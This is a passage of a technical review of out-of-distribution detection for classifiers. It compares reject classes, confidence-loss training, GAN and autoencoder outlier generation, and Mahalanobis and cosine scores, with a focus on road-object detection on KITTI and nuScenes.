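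Consider again a classifier whose input x is a single number. Trucks lie between 1 and 3, cars lie below 0, and the training outliers for the trucks lie at 4. Suppose that after training with the confidence loss, the truck logit exceeds the car logit by 2x up to x = 2 and by 8 − 2x beyond that. The gap is zero at 4, as the loss requires. But if the network has no further bend, the gap keeps falling past 4, so the car logit is larger than the truck logit there.

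Adding a reject class changes the outcome. Suppose a second classifier has logits of x for "truck" and −x for "car", and its logit for "reject" is 5x − 14 when x is positive.

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data there | trucks | last trucks | outliers | none | none |
| Confidence loss | truck, 98% | truck, 88% | 50% each | car, 98% | car, over 99.9% |
| Reject class | truck, 98% | truck, 88% | reject, 88% | reject, over 99.9% | reject, over 99.9% |

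Both classifiers fit their training data, but only the one with a reject class handles the empty space correctly. Its reject logit has to rise above the truck logit between positions 3 and 4, and the difference keeps growing if neither line bends again. With the confidence loss, the gap between the class logits has to fall to zero and stay there, which requires another bend of exactly the right size. If that bend leaves a slope of 0.1, confidence is 65% at position 10 and 99% at position 50.

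Outliers farther out would help constrain the slope. Suppose training keeps the gap between the logits within 0.2 of zero at each outlier, and the gap changes linearly with position beyond the nearest one. Outliers at positions 4 and 4.5 allow a slope of 0.8, enough for 99% confidence at position 10. Outliers at 4 and 20 allow a slope of at most 0.025, which limits confidence to 72% even at position 50. A thin layer of boundary samples therefore constrains the classifier's predictions much less than the same number of samples spread over a range of distances.

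The reject class isn't guaranteed to work either. Hein's theorem also applies to a network with K+1 outputs. It implies that one output will dominate far from the data, but not that this output will be "reject". A known class could still dominate in a direction that the training outliers don't cover.

### Pixels have a limited range

Each pixel value has a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be infinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. They tested whether the problem still occurs within the allowed range, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

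They generated images of random noise and multiplied each by the smallest factor that raised a classifier's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then clipped the pixel values to the allowed range. Depending on the dataset, 98.7% to 99.9% of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, so a typical image in the CIFAR-10 test was mostly white. Classifiers can therefore be highly confident on meaningless images even when pixel values stay within the allowed range, although a road camera would not normally record such images.

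Hein's group also trained networks to be unsure about noise images and the worst variation it could find near each image. The share of rescaled noise images with over 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for SVHN. As the theorem predicts, scaling by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence before the images were returned to the allowed range.

A simpler version of this training, without the search for worst variations, gives some evidence of how low confidence spreads between kinds of image. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, training on noise cut FPR95 on house numbers from 78.3% to 14.6%, but left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-100 photographs (71.5% before, 72.0% after). Low confidence spread beyond the noise, but not to photographs that resemble the training data. The boundary GAN relies on spread in the opposite direction, from near outliers to far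 ones, which this experiment doesn't test.

### Boundary samples on a plane

The Waterloo group tested that direction with two classes of points, one around (−10, 0) and the other around (10, 0). The test points covered the square from −50 to 50 on both axes. When the training outliers lay only along the boundary of the classes, the classifier trained with the confidence loss was still highly confident about points far from both classes. A classifier with a reject class, trained on the same kind of outliers, rejected those points. When the training outliers filled the whole square, the two classifiers did equally well.

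This seems to contradict the plots by Lee's group, where outliers from a square of −20 to 20 were enough to make a classifier unsure across the same large square. But those outliers filled an area around the data, while the Waterloo outliers followed its edge. As in the one-dimensional example, outliers at several distances constrain the slopes of the logits as well as their values. Both results are consistent with uncertainty spreading outward from a thick layer of outliers but not reliably from a thin one. Neither group directly tested the effect of the layer's thickness.

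The boundary GAN should ideally produce a thin layer of samples around the images. The number of samples needed to fill a thick layer grows very quickly with dimension, which is the problem that nearby outliers were meant to solve.

### What the GAN produces without an informed classifier

Lee's group showed a GAN producing boundary samples in two dimensions, but the classifier in that demonstration had already learned from scattered outliers where its confidence should be low. In actual use, the classifier has no outliers to learn from beforehand, because the generator is supposed to supply them.

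*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, the Waterloo paper that proposes the alternative, describes a test without this preparation. The data consisted of two classes on opposite patches of a sphere's surface, and the GAN and the classifier trained together from the start. After much tuning, the generator produced samples close to the data, but they lacked variety and left parts of the boundary uncovered.

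The researchers' explanation agrees with the idealised calculation of the joint objective, because nothing in the loss requires the samples to follow the entire boundary. The sphere evidence is limited to plots of one small dataset, and the samples might have covered more of the boundary with different settings. Still, poor coverage in three dimensions suggests that coverage would also be poor for images, which have thousands of pixel values.

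### When a reject class does worse

A reject class did better in the two-dimensional tests, but Lee's group had found the opposite with real images. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house numbers as outliers, once with the confidence loss and once with a reject class. (Their text swaps the two datasets, but the printed accuracies match CIFAR-10.) Both versions rejected more than 99% of house numbers. The version trained with the confidence loss also rejected 9.9% of photographs from TinyImageNet and 10.5% from LSUN, while the version with a reject class rejected none from either.

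The AUROC of the reject class on TinyImageNet was 5.2%, so the unfamiliar photograph got a higher confidence score than the familiar one in about 95% of pairs. Both versions did worse on these photographs than the same network with no outlier training. Lee's group attributes the reject class's low score to overfitting, because a class that explicitly represents outliers can become too specific to the outliers used in training.

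A later analysis makes this explanation more precise. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the scores that an ideal classifier would learn from each kind of training. Let p be the probability that an input comes from the training data and not from the training outliers. Let m be the probability of its most likely class, assuming that it does come from the training data. The ideal scores for K classes are:

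- **Reject class, scored by 1 minus the reject probability:** p.
- **Reject class, scored by the top known-class probability:** p × m.
- **Confidence loss, scored by the top class probability:** p × m + (1 − p)/K.

The next table applies these formulas to made-up probabilities for a ten-class photograph classifier trained with house numbers as outliers.

| Image | p | m | Reject score | Reject class, top known class | Confidence loss |
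|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, a known class | 97% | 95% | 97% | 92% | 92% |
| Bridge, an unknown class | 99% | 40% | 99% | 40% | 40% |
| House number | 1% | 60% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

The bridge looks even less like a house number than the cat does, so it gets a more familiar reject score. The other two scores also include the classifier's uncertainty about which class is correct, and that uncertainty marks the bridge as unfamiliar. The weakness may therefore be in the score used with the reject class, not in the class itself. Lee's group used 1 minus the reject probability as the score for its reject class and the top class probability as the score for the confidence loss.

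Bitterwolf's group repeated the comparison with a stronger network, again training on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers. Averaged over seven other outlier sets, AUROC was 88.4% for the confidence loss and 83.6% for the reject-class network's reject score. Scoring the same reject-class network by its highest known-class probability instead raised its AUROC to 89.6%, slightly above the confidence loss.

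The reject score trails almost entirely because of one outlier set, uniform noise, on which its AUROC was 58.3%. Without that set, the average AUROC is 87.8% for the reject score and 87.9% for the confidence loss. The reject score has the better FPR95, at 54.3% compared with 63.7% for the confidence loss. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, however, the reject score had the worse average on both measures, and its AUROC was about 5 points lower even without the noise. The retest therefore only partly supports the explanation by Lee's group, and it produced no AUROC as extreme as 5%.

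The choice between a reject class and the confidence loss matters less when the training outliers are varied. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) trained a reject class on 100,000 assorted real images and disputed the earlier conclusion against such classes. When set to catch 95% of LSUN scenes, their CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of familiar images, compared with a published 12.1% for the confidence loss. (This version of FPR95 counts false alarms on familiar images.) But they took the confidence-loss results from another paper, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both designs the same way and found almost no difference. Over five combinations of training data and varied real outliers, the average FPR95 was 19.5% for the confidence loss and 19.3% for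 the reject score, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary classifier.

In some cases, only a reject class can work. Bitterwolf's group gives the example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs by country and the other is the same everywhere. For a photograph of the common side, the correct prediction is equal probability for every country. The confidence loss trains the classifier to make the same prediction for a poker chip, so its output can't distinguish the two. A classifier with a reject class can separate them because it has an output for "not a coin". A distant vehicle that could be either a car or a truck raises a similar problem.

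None of this shows which design is better for generated boundary samples. The formulas apply only where training data or training outliers occur. A thin layer of boundary samples leaves most of the input space with neither, so predictions there depend on how the network extrapolates. The Waterloo test compared both designs on boundary samples, but only in two dimensions. The image comparisons by the three other groups all used real outliers.

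### Sampling around the data with an autoencoder

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* instead calculates where to place outliers around the data, without adversarial training. It assumes that the images of each class lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. To enclose a class, some outliers should lie just off this surface, and others should lie on it but outside the region that the class occupies.

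To find the surface, the group trained a conditional variational autoencoder. It takes an image and its class label as input and encodes the image as a distribution over latent codes instead of a single code. Each code has 8 numbers for MNIST and 10 for Fashion-MNIST, while each image has 784 pixels. Small changes to a code move the decoded image along the surface.

**Off-manifold samples** come from moving a training image x at right angles to the surface:

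1. Encode x and calculate the Jacobian of the decoder, a table of how much each pixel changes with each number in the code. Its columns are the directions along the surface.
2. Choose a random direction v of length 1 that is perpendicular to all of these columns. For MNIST, 784 − 8 = 776 independent directions qualify.
3. Add a step in that direction, $\tilde{x} = x + \beta v$, with β drawn at random between 0.1 and 1. (This β is a distance and has nothing to do with the penalty weight in the confidence loss.)

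For example, a decoder for three-pixel images might turn a single number z into (z, 2z, 0). The surface is then a line in the direction (1, 2, 0), and (0, 0, 1) is perpendicular to it. A step of 0.5 in that perpendicular direction changes the image (0.3, 0.6, 0) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.5), which brightens a pixel that is black in every training image. The group observed the same effect on real images, where samples made this way differed from the originals mostly in the background.

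A step of length 1 spread over 784 pixels has a root mean square change of about 0.036 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical off-manifold sample is a training digit with faint noise. The classifier could therefore learn to reject slight background disturbances without learning much about unfamiliar shapes.

**On-manifold samples** change the object itself. For each class, the group encoded the training images and fitted a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to their codes. It then found the Mahalanobis distance r that takes in 95% of the images, where the Mahalanobis distance measures how far a code is from the mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction. New codes z come from the surface of the ellipsoid

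$$(z - \mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu) = r^2,$$

and the decoder turns them into images. With two latent numbers whose standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, for example, r is about 2.45 for a perfect Gaussian. The ellipsoid is then an ellipse that extends 4.9 from the mean in one direction and 1.2 in the other.

Unlike the boundary GAN, this construction surrounds each class automatically, at least in latent space. But it depends on the codes of each class forming a single Gaussian cloud. If they form two clumps, the ellipsoid encloses the gap between them, but no samples fall there. Also, 5% of the training images lie outside the ellipsoid, so some generated samples may look like valid members of their class.

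Covering the off-manifold directions thoroughly would take many samples per training image, which the researchers say requires a lot of computation, but they found that a few were enough to improve detection. They trained a classifier with a reject class on both kinds of sample, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 99.0% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 91.9% to 91.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

### Results on digits and clothing

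The table compares the FPR95 (lower is better) of this method, the boundary GAN, and the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. The last row uses random points on a sphere around the origin that passes through the farthest training image. These points can have negative pixel values, so they test behaviour outside the normal range of images.

| Known classes | Test outliers | Autoencoder samples | Boundary GAN | Ordinary classifier |
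|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | EMNIST handwritten letters | 1.6% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST typeface letters | 0.0% | 26.5% | 13.1% |
| Digits 0–4 | EMNIST handwritten letters | 3.7% | 22.1% | 25.3% |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 23.0% | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 4.1% | 87.4% | 84.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes 0–4 | Fashion-MNIST, classes 5–9 | 19.7% | 55.8% | 73.5% |
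| Fashion-MNIST | Points on a sphere | 0.6% | 99.3% | 97.2% |

The autoencoder samples greatly improved detection in six of the seven tests. The boundary GAN did worse than the ordinary classifier in five of them. On the sphere, the classifier trained with the boundary GAN accepted nearly every point in a region where its training should have made it uncertain, which agrees with the criticism of the confidence loss. But the two methods differ both in how they generate samples and in what they train the classifier to do with them. Training a reject class on the GAN's samples, or using the confidence loss with the autoencoder's, would show which difference matters.

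None of the generated outliers helped on unseen digits. A classifier trained on the digits 0 to 4 accepted 18.2% of the digits 5 to 9 (FPR95) with ordinary training, 21.9% with the boundary GAN and 23.0% with the autoencoder samples. Ordinary training also had the highest AUROC, at 94.2%, compared with 92.9% for the boundary GAN and 93.8% for the autoencoder samples. Averaging the ordinary classifier's predictions over random dropout lowered its FPR95 to 15.7%.

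The result on handwritten letters suggests a reason. Hein's group points out that a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1, so a classifier that judged only shape should accept some letters. Each letter makes up about 4% of the EMNIST set, but the classifier trained with autoencoder samples accepted only 1.6% of all the letters. Even if every accepted letter were an "o", it would have rejected more than half of the "o"s. It may therefore have learned to detect small differences in how the two datasets were prepared. This would be consistent with training on digits with faint background noise. The digits 5 to 9 come from the same dataset as 0 to 4, so the classifier could not use such differences to reject them.

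The Fashion-MNIST split shows that generated outliers can help with unseen classes from the same dataset, but only one of those classes closely resembles a known class. The known classes are T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses and coats, and the unseen ones are sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. Shirts are the similar class, and they make up a fifth of the unseen images. A detector that accepted every shirt and rejected all other unseen images would have an FPR95 of 20%, close to the observed 19.7%. The detector may be doing this, which would match the failure on digits, but the paper doesn't break the result down by class.

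The comparison also favored the new method in two ways. The researchers chose its settings partly by how well it detected notMNIST in the digit experiments and EMNIST in the clothing experiments, so tuning used real outliers. They also reported the better of two scores, the reject probability and the top known-class probability. These advantages don't as easily explain the large gains on other outlier sets, such as digits shown to a clothing classifier.

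All of these images are small and greyscale. The group planned to test colour photographs, but a thesis by one of its members, *Training Reject-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection via Explicit Boundary Sample Generation* (Vernekar, 2020), again reports results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Photographs would be a harder test because their manifold is more complicated and an autoencoder with so few latent dimensions would lose most of their detail.

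## Road-object classification with GAN samples and class-conditioned Gaussians

Most of the experiments so far used tiny images, such as the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. Nitsch and colleagues trained a version of the boundary GAN on crops from road scenes, which have 16 to 48 times as many pixels. They also replaced the softmax score with a distance score. After training, they recorded the usual logits of each class and measured how far a new object's logits were from them. Using the GAN with this score gave much better AUPR-in but somewhat worse AUPR-out than using it with softmax.

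### The three losses

The discriminator D, the generator G and the classifier each have a loss to minimise:

$$L_D = -\log D(x) - \log(1 - D(G(z))),$$

$$L_G = -\log D(G(z)) + \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta(\cdot|G(z)) \,\|\, U),$$

$$L_C = -\log P_\theta(y|x) + \mathrm{KL}(P_\theta(\cdot|G(z)) \,\|\, U).$$

Here x is a real road object with label y, z is a vector of 100 random numbers, and U is the uniform distribution over the classes. Each training step updates the three networks in this order, as in the original boundary GAN.

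The losses differ slightly from the original ones. The generator is trained to maximize log D(G(z)), the variant that gives a stronger gradient early in training. The uniformity penalty has no adjustable weight, so β is effectively 1. The printed formulas also use KL(P‖U) instead of KL(U‖P), a change the paper doesn't comment on. If the code follows the formulas, the classifier learns least from the generated samples on which it is most overconfident.

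The original GAN was unstable on road images, so Nitsch's group redesigned it. The new discriminator has only two convolutional layers, with larger 5 by 5 pixel filters that the group thought might suit larger images. It replaces batch normalisation with dropout, which worked better in the group's trials. The generator now begins with a fully connected layer, which made it train faster. The classifier is still VGG-13. The group reports no measurements for the individual changes, so it's unclear which of them the method needs.

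### A mean and a covariance for each class

After training, Nitsch and colleagues keep the classifier's weights fixed and run the training images through it. For each class, they calculate the mean and covariance of the logits, which define a Gaussian.

The Gaussians describe the bottleneck layer's activations, which differ from image to image. One sentence in the paper misleadingly calls them distributions "over the weights of the bottleneck layer", but a trained network has the same weights for every image. The paper later equates the bottleneck vector with the logits, so a network for four classes has four numbers in each mean and ten distinct numbers in each covariance matrix.

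For a new image with logits x, softmax first chooses the most likely class c. The squared Mahalanobis distance to that class is

$$d^2 = (x - \mu_c)^T \Sigma_c^{-1} (x - \mu_c),$$

where $\mu_c$ is the class mean and $\Sigma_c$ its covariance.

The distance has no upper limit, so the group converts it into a probability. If the logits of a class follow a Gaussian, d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per logit. The tail probability beyond d² is the share of class members expected to lie at least as far from the mean as the input. The conversion doesn't change the order of the inputs, apart from rounding, so results for the chi-square score also hold for the Mahalanobis distance.

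The group's other score is the cosine similarity,

$$\frac{x \cdot \mu_c}{|x|\,|\mu_c|},$$

which is 1 when the logits point in exactly the same direction as the class mean and falls as the angle between them grows.

Suppose a network classifies cars, trucks and pedestrians, and its logits for cars are uncorrelated, with a mean of (8, 1, 1) and variances of 4, 1 and 1. The network would label all five vectors in the table "car".

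| Logits | Squared distance | Chi-square tail | Cosine | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 1) | 0 | 100% | 1 | 99.8% |
| (4, 2, 3) | 9 | 2.9% | 0.85 | 67% |
| (16, 2, 2) | 18 | 0.04% | 1 | over 99.9% |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 14.6 | 0.2% | 1 | 50% |
| (4, −3, −3) | 36 | under 0.01% | 0.55 | 99.8% |

The logits (4, 2, 3) differ from the mean by −4, 1 and 2, so the squared distance is 16/4 + 1/1 + 4/1 = 9. By all three scores, this object is less typical than the average car.

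The chi-square score and the cosine give conflicting results for (16, 2, 2), which is twice the mean and could come from an unusually clear picture of a car. The chi-square score ranks it as a worse match than (4, 2, 3), but its cosine is 1 because the cosine ignores length. For the same reason, the cosine is also 1 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a response only a tenth as strong as usual, for which softmax gives low confidence.

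The last row is the average car's logits with 4 subtracted from each. The subtraction changes the vector's direction, and therefore the cosine, but not the softmax output.

The cosine uses only the mean of each Gaussian, so neither the covariance nor the assumption that the logits follow a Gaussian affects it.

### The earlier Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) had introduced a detector based on class-conditioned Gaussians in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The same four researchers also designed the boundary GAN.

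Their argument starts from a link between Gaussians and softmax. Let f be the features that a network computes just before its logits. Suppose that the features of each class follow a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_c$, and that all classes share one covariance Σ. If $\beta_c$ is the frequency of class c, Bayes' rule makes the probability of that class proportional to

$$\beta_c \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(f - \mu_c)^T \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu_c)\right).$$

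Expanding the exponent gives the term $f^T \Sigma^{-1} f$, which is the same for every class and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The remaining terms form a linear function of f for each class, so the result is a softmax classifier.

The cancelled term contains information that a detector needs, and the Mahalanobis distance keeps it. For a single feature with a variance of 1 and class means of −1 and 1, softmax is almost certain of the second class at f = 10, although the input is nine standard deviations from that class's mean.

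The derivation shows that Gaussian features lead to softmax, but it doesn't show that a softmax classifier must have Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. They support this with the finding that assigning each image to the nearest class mean, measured by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as softmax.

Their score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class. The road study's version differs in three ways:

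- It uses logits in place of the features before them.
- It fits a separate covariance for each class.
- It measures the distance to the class that softmax predicts, even if another class is nearer.

Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class is practical with four logits. With the 512 features of the ResNet that Lee's group used, each matrix would have more than 130,000 distinct entries.

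### Which parts need outliers

Nitsch and colleagues left the earlier detector out of their comparison because it requires OOD data during development. The full method does require such data, but the basic distance does not, because its only parameters are the means and the covariance, which come from training images alone.

Lee and colleagues then added two refinements that do have settings. The first changes every pixel of a new image slightly before scoring it, in the direction that brings the image closer to the nearest class. This tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of outliers. The second calculates a distance at several layers of the network and adds the distances up with different weights. The group chose the weights, and the size of the pixel change from 11 values, using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the test's outlier set.

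They also tried choosing the settings without real outliers, using familiar images altered to fool the classifier instead. The table shows results for a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as outliers.

| Score | Real outliers used for | TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | nothing | 32.5% |
| Basic Mahalanobis distance | nothing | 54.5% |
| With altered pixels | size of the change | 92.3% |
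| With several layers | layer weights | 91.5% |
| With both | both | 96.4% |
| With both, set on altered familiar images | nothing | 75.8% |

Most of the detector's advantage comes from the refinements, and part of it depends on having the right outliers. The loss was larger on CIFAR-100, where tuning the detector on altered familiar images reduced its true negative rate on house numbers from 91.9% to 41.9%, although softmax reached only 20.3%. The basic distance would still have been a fair baseline for the road study, and without it the choice of logits over features is harder to judge.

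Lee's group had also combined GAN training with Gaussians in a supplementary experiment, where the full Mahalanobis detector did better on a classifier trained with the boundary GAN than on an ordinary one. But even with an ordinary classifier, the detector tended to beat ODIN, a refined softmax score, on the GAN-trained classifier. So the choice of score seemed to matter more than the GAN even on small images. The road study added larger images, the cosine score and a version that needs no outliers for tuning.

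### Results on KITTI and nuScenes

Nitsch and colleagues took cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings from around Karlsruhe in Germany. They also took ten classes, including buses, barriers and traffic cones, from nuScenes, another driving dataset. They trained separate networks on each dataset, with and without the GAN, and used the ImageNet test photographs as test outliers.

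| Known objects | Measure | Ordinary training, softmax | Ordinary training, cosine | GAN training, softmax | GAN training, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | AUPR-in | 62.14% | 81.34% | 78.95% | 89.86% |
| nuScenes | AUPR-in | 64.52% | 88.82% | 74.97% | 91.51% |
| KITTI | AUPR-out | 86.42% | 80.08% | 94.67% | 90.25% |
| nuScenes | AUPR-out | 81.67% | 82.84% | 90.64% | 87.90% |

GAN training improved all eight figures it could have improved. The generated samples therefore seem to have helped the networks with real outliers they had never seen. Accuracy on familiar objects hardly changed, going from 94.1% to 93.3% on KITTI and from 88.6% to 88.9% on nuScenes.

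For AUPR-in, however, the choice of score mattered more than GAN training. Switching an ordinary network from softmax to the cosine score added 19 points on KITTI and 24 on nuScenes, while GAN training with softmax added 17 and 10. With the cosine score, GAN training added another 9 points on KITTI but fewer than 3 on nuScenes.

The methods rank differently on AUPR-out. GAN training with softmax scored highest on both datasets, and switching to the cosine lowered its score by 4 points on KITTI and 3 on nuScenes. Nitsch's group treats AUPR-in as the central measure, but it isn't obvious that detecting outliers, such as a deer, should matter less for a vehicle.

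The GAN barely improved the chi-square score's AUPR-in, which rose from 76.12% to 76.40% on KITTI and from 65.92% to 66.97% on nuScenes. AUPR-out fell by 4.5 points on KITTI and 0.7 on nuScenes. The group suggests that a better covariance estimate might help. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the main problem, since even the rarest KITTI class has about a thousand labelled objects in the full dataset, and its covariance has only ten distinct entries.

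Another possibility is that GAN training makes the classifier less certain about some real cars. The logits for cars would then spread out, which would increase the fitted variances and shrink the computed distances to outliers. In the example above, doubling every standard deviation cuts the squared distance of (4, 2, 3) from 9 to 2.25. Larger variances wouldn't affect the cosine, which ignores them. The study doesn't test this explanation.

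The researchers also ran each image 100 times with dropout at test time and measured how much the runs disagreed. This disagreement had the lowest AUPR-in of all the scores in every setting, between 55% and 60%. It also needs far more computation than a vehicle can easily spare, while the cosine needs only a single run and one short calculation.

### Known classes among the outliers

The ImageNet test set has no public labels, so Nitsch and colleagues couldn't remove pictures of cars and other familiar objects. A detector that correctly accepts one of these pictures is marked wrong. The researchers consider the overlap small and suggest that it explains the cosine's lower AUPR-out.

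The effect should be much larger on AUPR-in, though. Suppose a test contains 100 road objects and 500 ImageNet images, five of which show ordinary cars. A detector gives the five cars its highest confidence scores and ranks everything else perfectly. AUPR-in is calculated starting with the most confident inputs, so the five cars lower the precision from the start and AUPR-in falls to 85%. AUPR-out starts with the least confident inputs, so the cars come last and have little effect, and AUPR-out is 99.8%.

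Overlap would thus lower AUPR-in, where the cosine did best. The cosine's lower AUPR-out more likely means that it gives very low scores to some real road objects.

### The repeated detection accuracy

Detection accuracy, the share of correct decisions at the best threshold, is the study's hardest measure to interpret. The table lists all results, including those from the 100 dropout runs.

| Training | Score | KITTI | nuScenes |
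|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax | 51.98% | 83.85% |
| Ordinary | 100 runs | 84.61% | 83.76% |
| Ordinary | Chi-square | 86.49% | 83.80% |
| Ordinary | Cosine | 86.15% | 84.98% |
| GAN | Softmax | 84.61% | 87.40% |
| GAN | 100 runs | 84.61% | 83.79% |
| GAN | Chi-square | 88.16% | 83.83% |
| GAN | Cosine | 89.61% | 87.13% |

Three of the KITTI results are exactly 84.61%, and five of the nuScenes results lie within 0.1 points of each other. A detector that puts every input in the larger group has an accuracy equal to that group's share of the test images, so 84.61% could be the share of ImageNet images in the test.

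The paper doesn't give the set sizes, but other sources allow a rough check. Dataset Ninja, a website that catalogues image datasets, counts 35,950 objects in KITTI's labelled images: 28,742 cars, 4,487 pedestrians, 1,627 cyclists and 1,094 trucks. The standard ImageNet test set has 100,000 images. If the test included about half of the KITTI objects, ImageNet images would make up 84.8% of it. A share of 84.61% would require about 18,200 KITTI objects, or 51% of the total.

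The match is close, but it conflicts with the other figures. A threshold beats rejecting everything if it accepts more road objects than ImageNet images, which means a precision above 50%. If no threshold does this, precision never exceeds 50%, and neither can AUPR-in. Yet the GAN-trained network with softmax has an accuracy of 84.61% and an AUPR-in of 78.95%. The conflict remains if road objects are the larger group, because the same reasoning would then limit AUPR-out to 50%, and it is 94.67%.

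Two other numbers don't fit. Softmax with ordinary training scored 51.98%, far below the supposed minimum. The chi-square score after GAN training has an AUPR-out of 60.71%, but if 84.61% of the test images were outliers, even the worst possible ranking would have about 66%.

Weighting the two groups equally would lower the minimum to 50% and make the 51.98% possible, but it would not explain the three identical results from two networks. The printed formula for detection accuracy is also wrong, since it gives the lowest error rate. The detection accuracies are therefore poor evidence for or against any of the scores, and small differences in AUPR also call for some caution. The gaps of 10 to 24 points in AUPR-in between softmax and the cosine are harder to dismiss.

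### How far ImageNet is from the road

The outliers were also easy to detect in some respects. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of subjects such as animals and household objects, and very few resemble a crop from a vehicle's camera. Differences in image quality may also make them easier to detect. According to Dataset Ninja, the average KITTI car is 67 pixels high, while the network's input is 192 pixels high. If the researchers enlarged the crops to fit, an average car was stretched almost threefold and would look blurry. Most ImageNet photographs would have had to be shrunk, which keeps them sharp.

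A network could then detect many outliers by their sharpness. GAN images also differ from real crops in fine texture, so training on them might teach the network to respond to this kind of difference. That would improve detection of those outliers, but not of a deer recorded by the same camera as the cars.

The two driving datasets could have provided a nearer test, since the KITTI network was not trained to recognize barriers, buses or traffic cones. The paper instead shows three photographs of road users from outside nuScenes. The GAN-trained softmax and cosine networks both accepted an ordinary car and rejected a beer bike, a pedal-powered bar found in some German cities. The softmax network classified a Viennese horse-drawn carriage as a car with high certainty, while the cosine network rejected it. Cases like the carriage matter on a road, but the paper shows only one, uses only two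 training datasets, and reports no repeated runs or error bars.

### Why length causes trouble

Later research gives a likely reason for the cosine's advantage over the chi-square score. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined the pre-logit features of 44 networks trained on ImageNet. If these features followed the fitted Gaussians, the vectors within a class would all have similar lengths. In many networks the lengths varied much more than that, both within classes and between them.

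In one such network, SwinV2-B, images with long feature vectors nearly always got scores typical of outliers, and images with short vectors got scores typical of familiar ones, whether or not the images were familiar. Single-colour images tend to produce short vectors, which helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept them.

The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before fitting the Gaussians and before scoring. In the car example, (8, 1, 1), (16, 2, 2) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would all become the same vector. For SwinV2-B, this reduced FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, an outlier set whose makers had removed familiar classes. Average FPR95 over all 44 networks and five outlier sets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for maximum softmax. All but three networks improved, and in two of those three the feature lengths had already been close to those expected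 under a Gaussian.

Cosine similarity also discards length. But Müller and Hein found that the normalised Mahalanobis distance beat cosine similarity in every case they considered, so the covariance is useful once length no longer distorts it. This suggests normalising the road detector's logits before fitting the Gaussians. How much this would help is uncertain, because a covariance over four logits captures far less than one over several hundred features.

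### When the features lack the signal

Normalising can't help if a network's features are alike for familiar and unfamiliar objects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows this with an outlier class whose features overlap those of the known classes, for which the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to guessing. In other cases, the features contained useful information, but irrelevant features obscured it. With only the best features kept, the Mahalanobis distance outperformed several refined versions of it, but choosing those features required knowledge of the outliers.

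*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a related failure in networks trained on a single kind of image. The features of such a network may vary in only a few directions, while familiar and OOD inputs differ in directions where the features barely vary. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in those directions because it divides by a tiny variance, but detectors often add a constant to every variance to keep the calculation stable, which limits the effect. For example, a deviation of 0.05 in a direction with a variance of 0.0001 contributes 25 to the squared distance, but only about 0.25 if 0.01 is added to the variance. The paper's theorem covers a different score, the distance to the nearest training examples, and this argument extends it to the Mahalanobis distance.

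A network trained only to distinguish cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians might well have features of this kind, since that task doesn't require it to represent antlers. Training on outliers could in principle lead it to learn more varied features, but the flat chi-square results on KITTI and nuScenes give little reason to think that GAN samples have this effect.

*MahaVar* (2026) adds the variance of an input's distances from the classes to the usual score. A familiar car should be close to one class and far from the others, with squared distances of perhaps 1, 30 and 28. A deer might be about equally far from all of them, at 20, 22 and 21. The paper also gives theoretical conditions under which familiar inputs have the higher variance.

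Results outside image classification are just as mixed. In a test of robots on inspection tasks, *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis distance identified every OOD case at all the thresholds tried but tended to overfit the data used to set it up. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applied the distance to distorted recordings of brain activity. It beat the scores based on the network's predictions when the researchers shuffled the channels or changed the sampling rate, but it did consistently worse than guessing when they filtered out low frequencies.

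### Road scenes from other places

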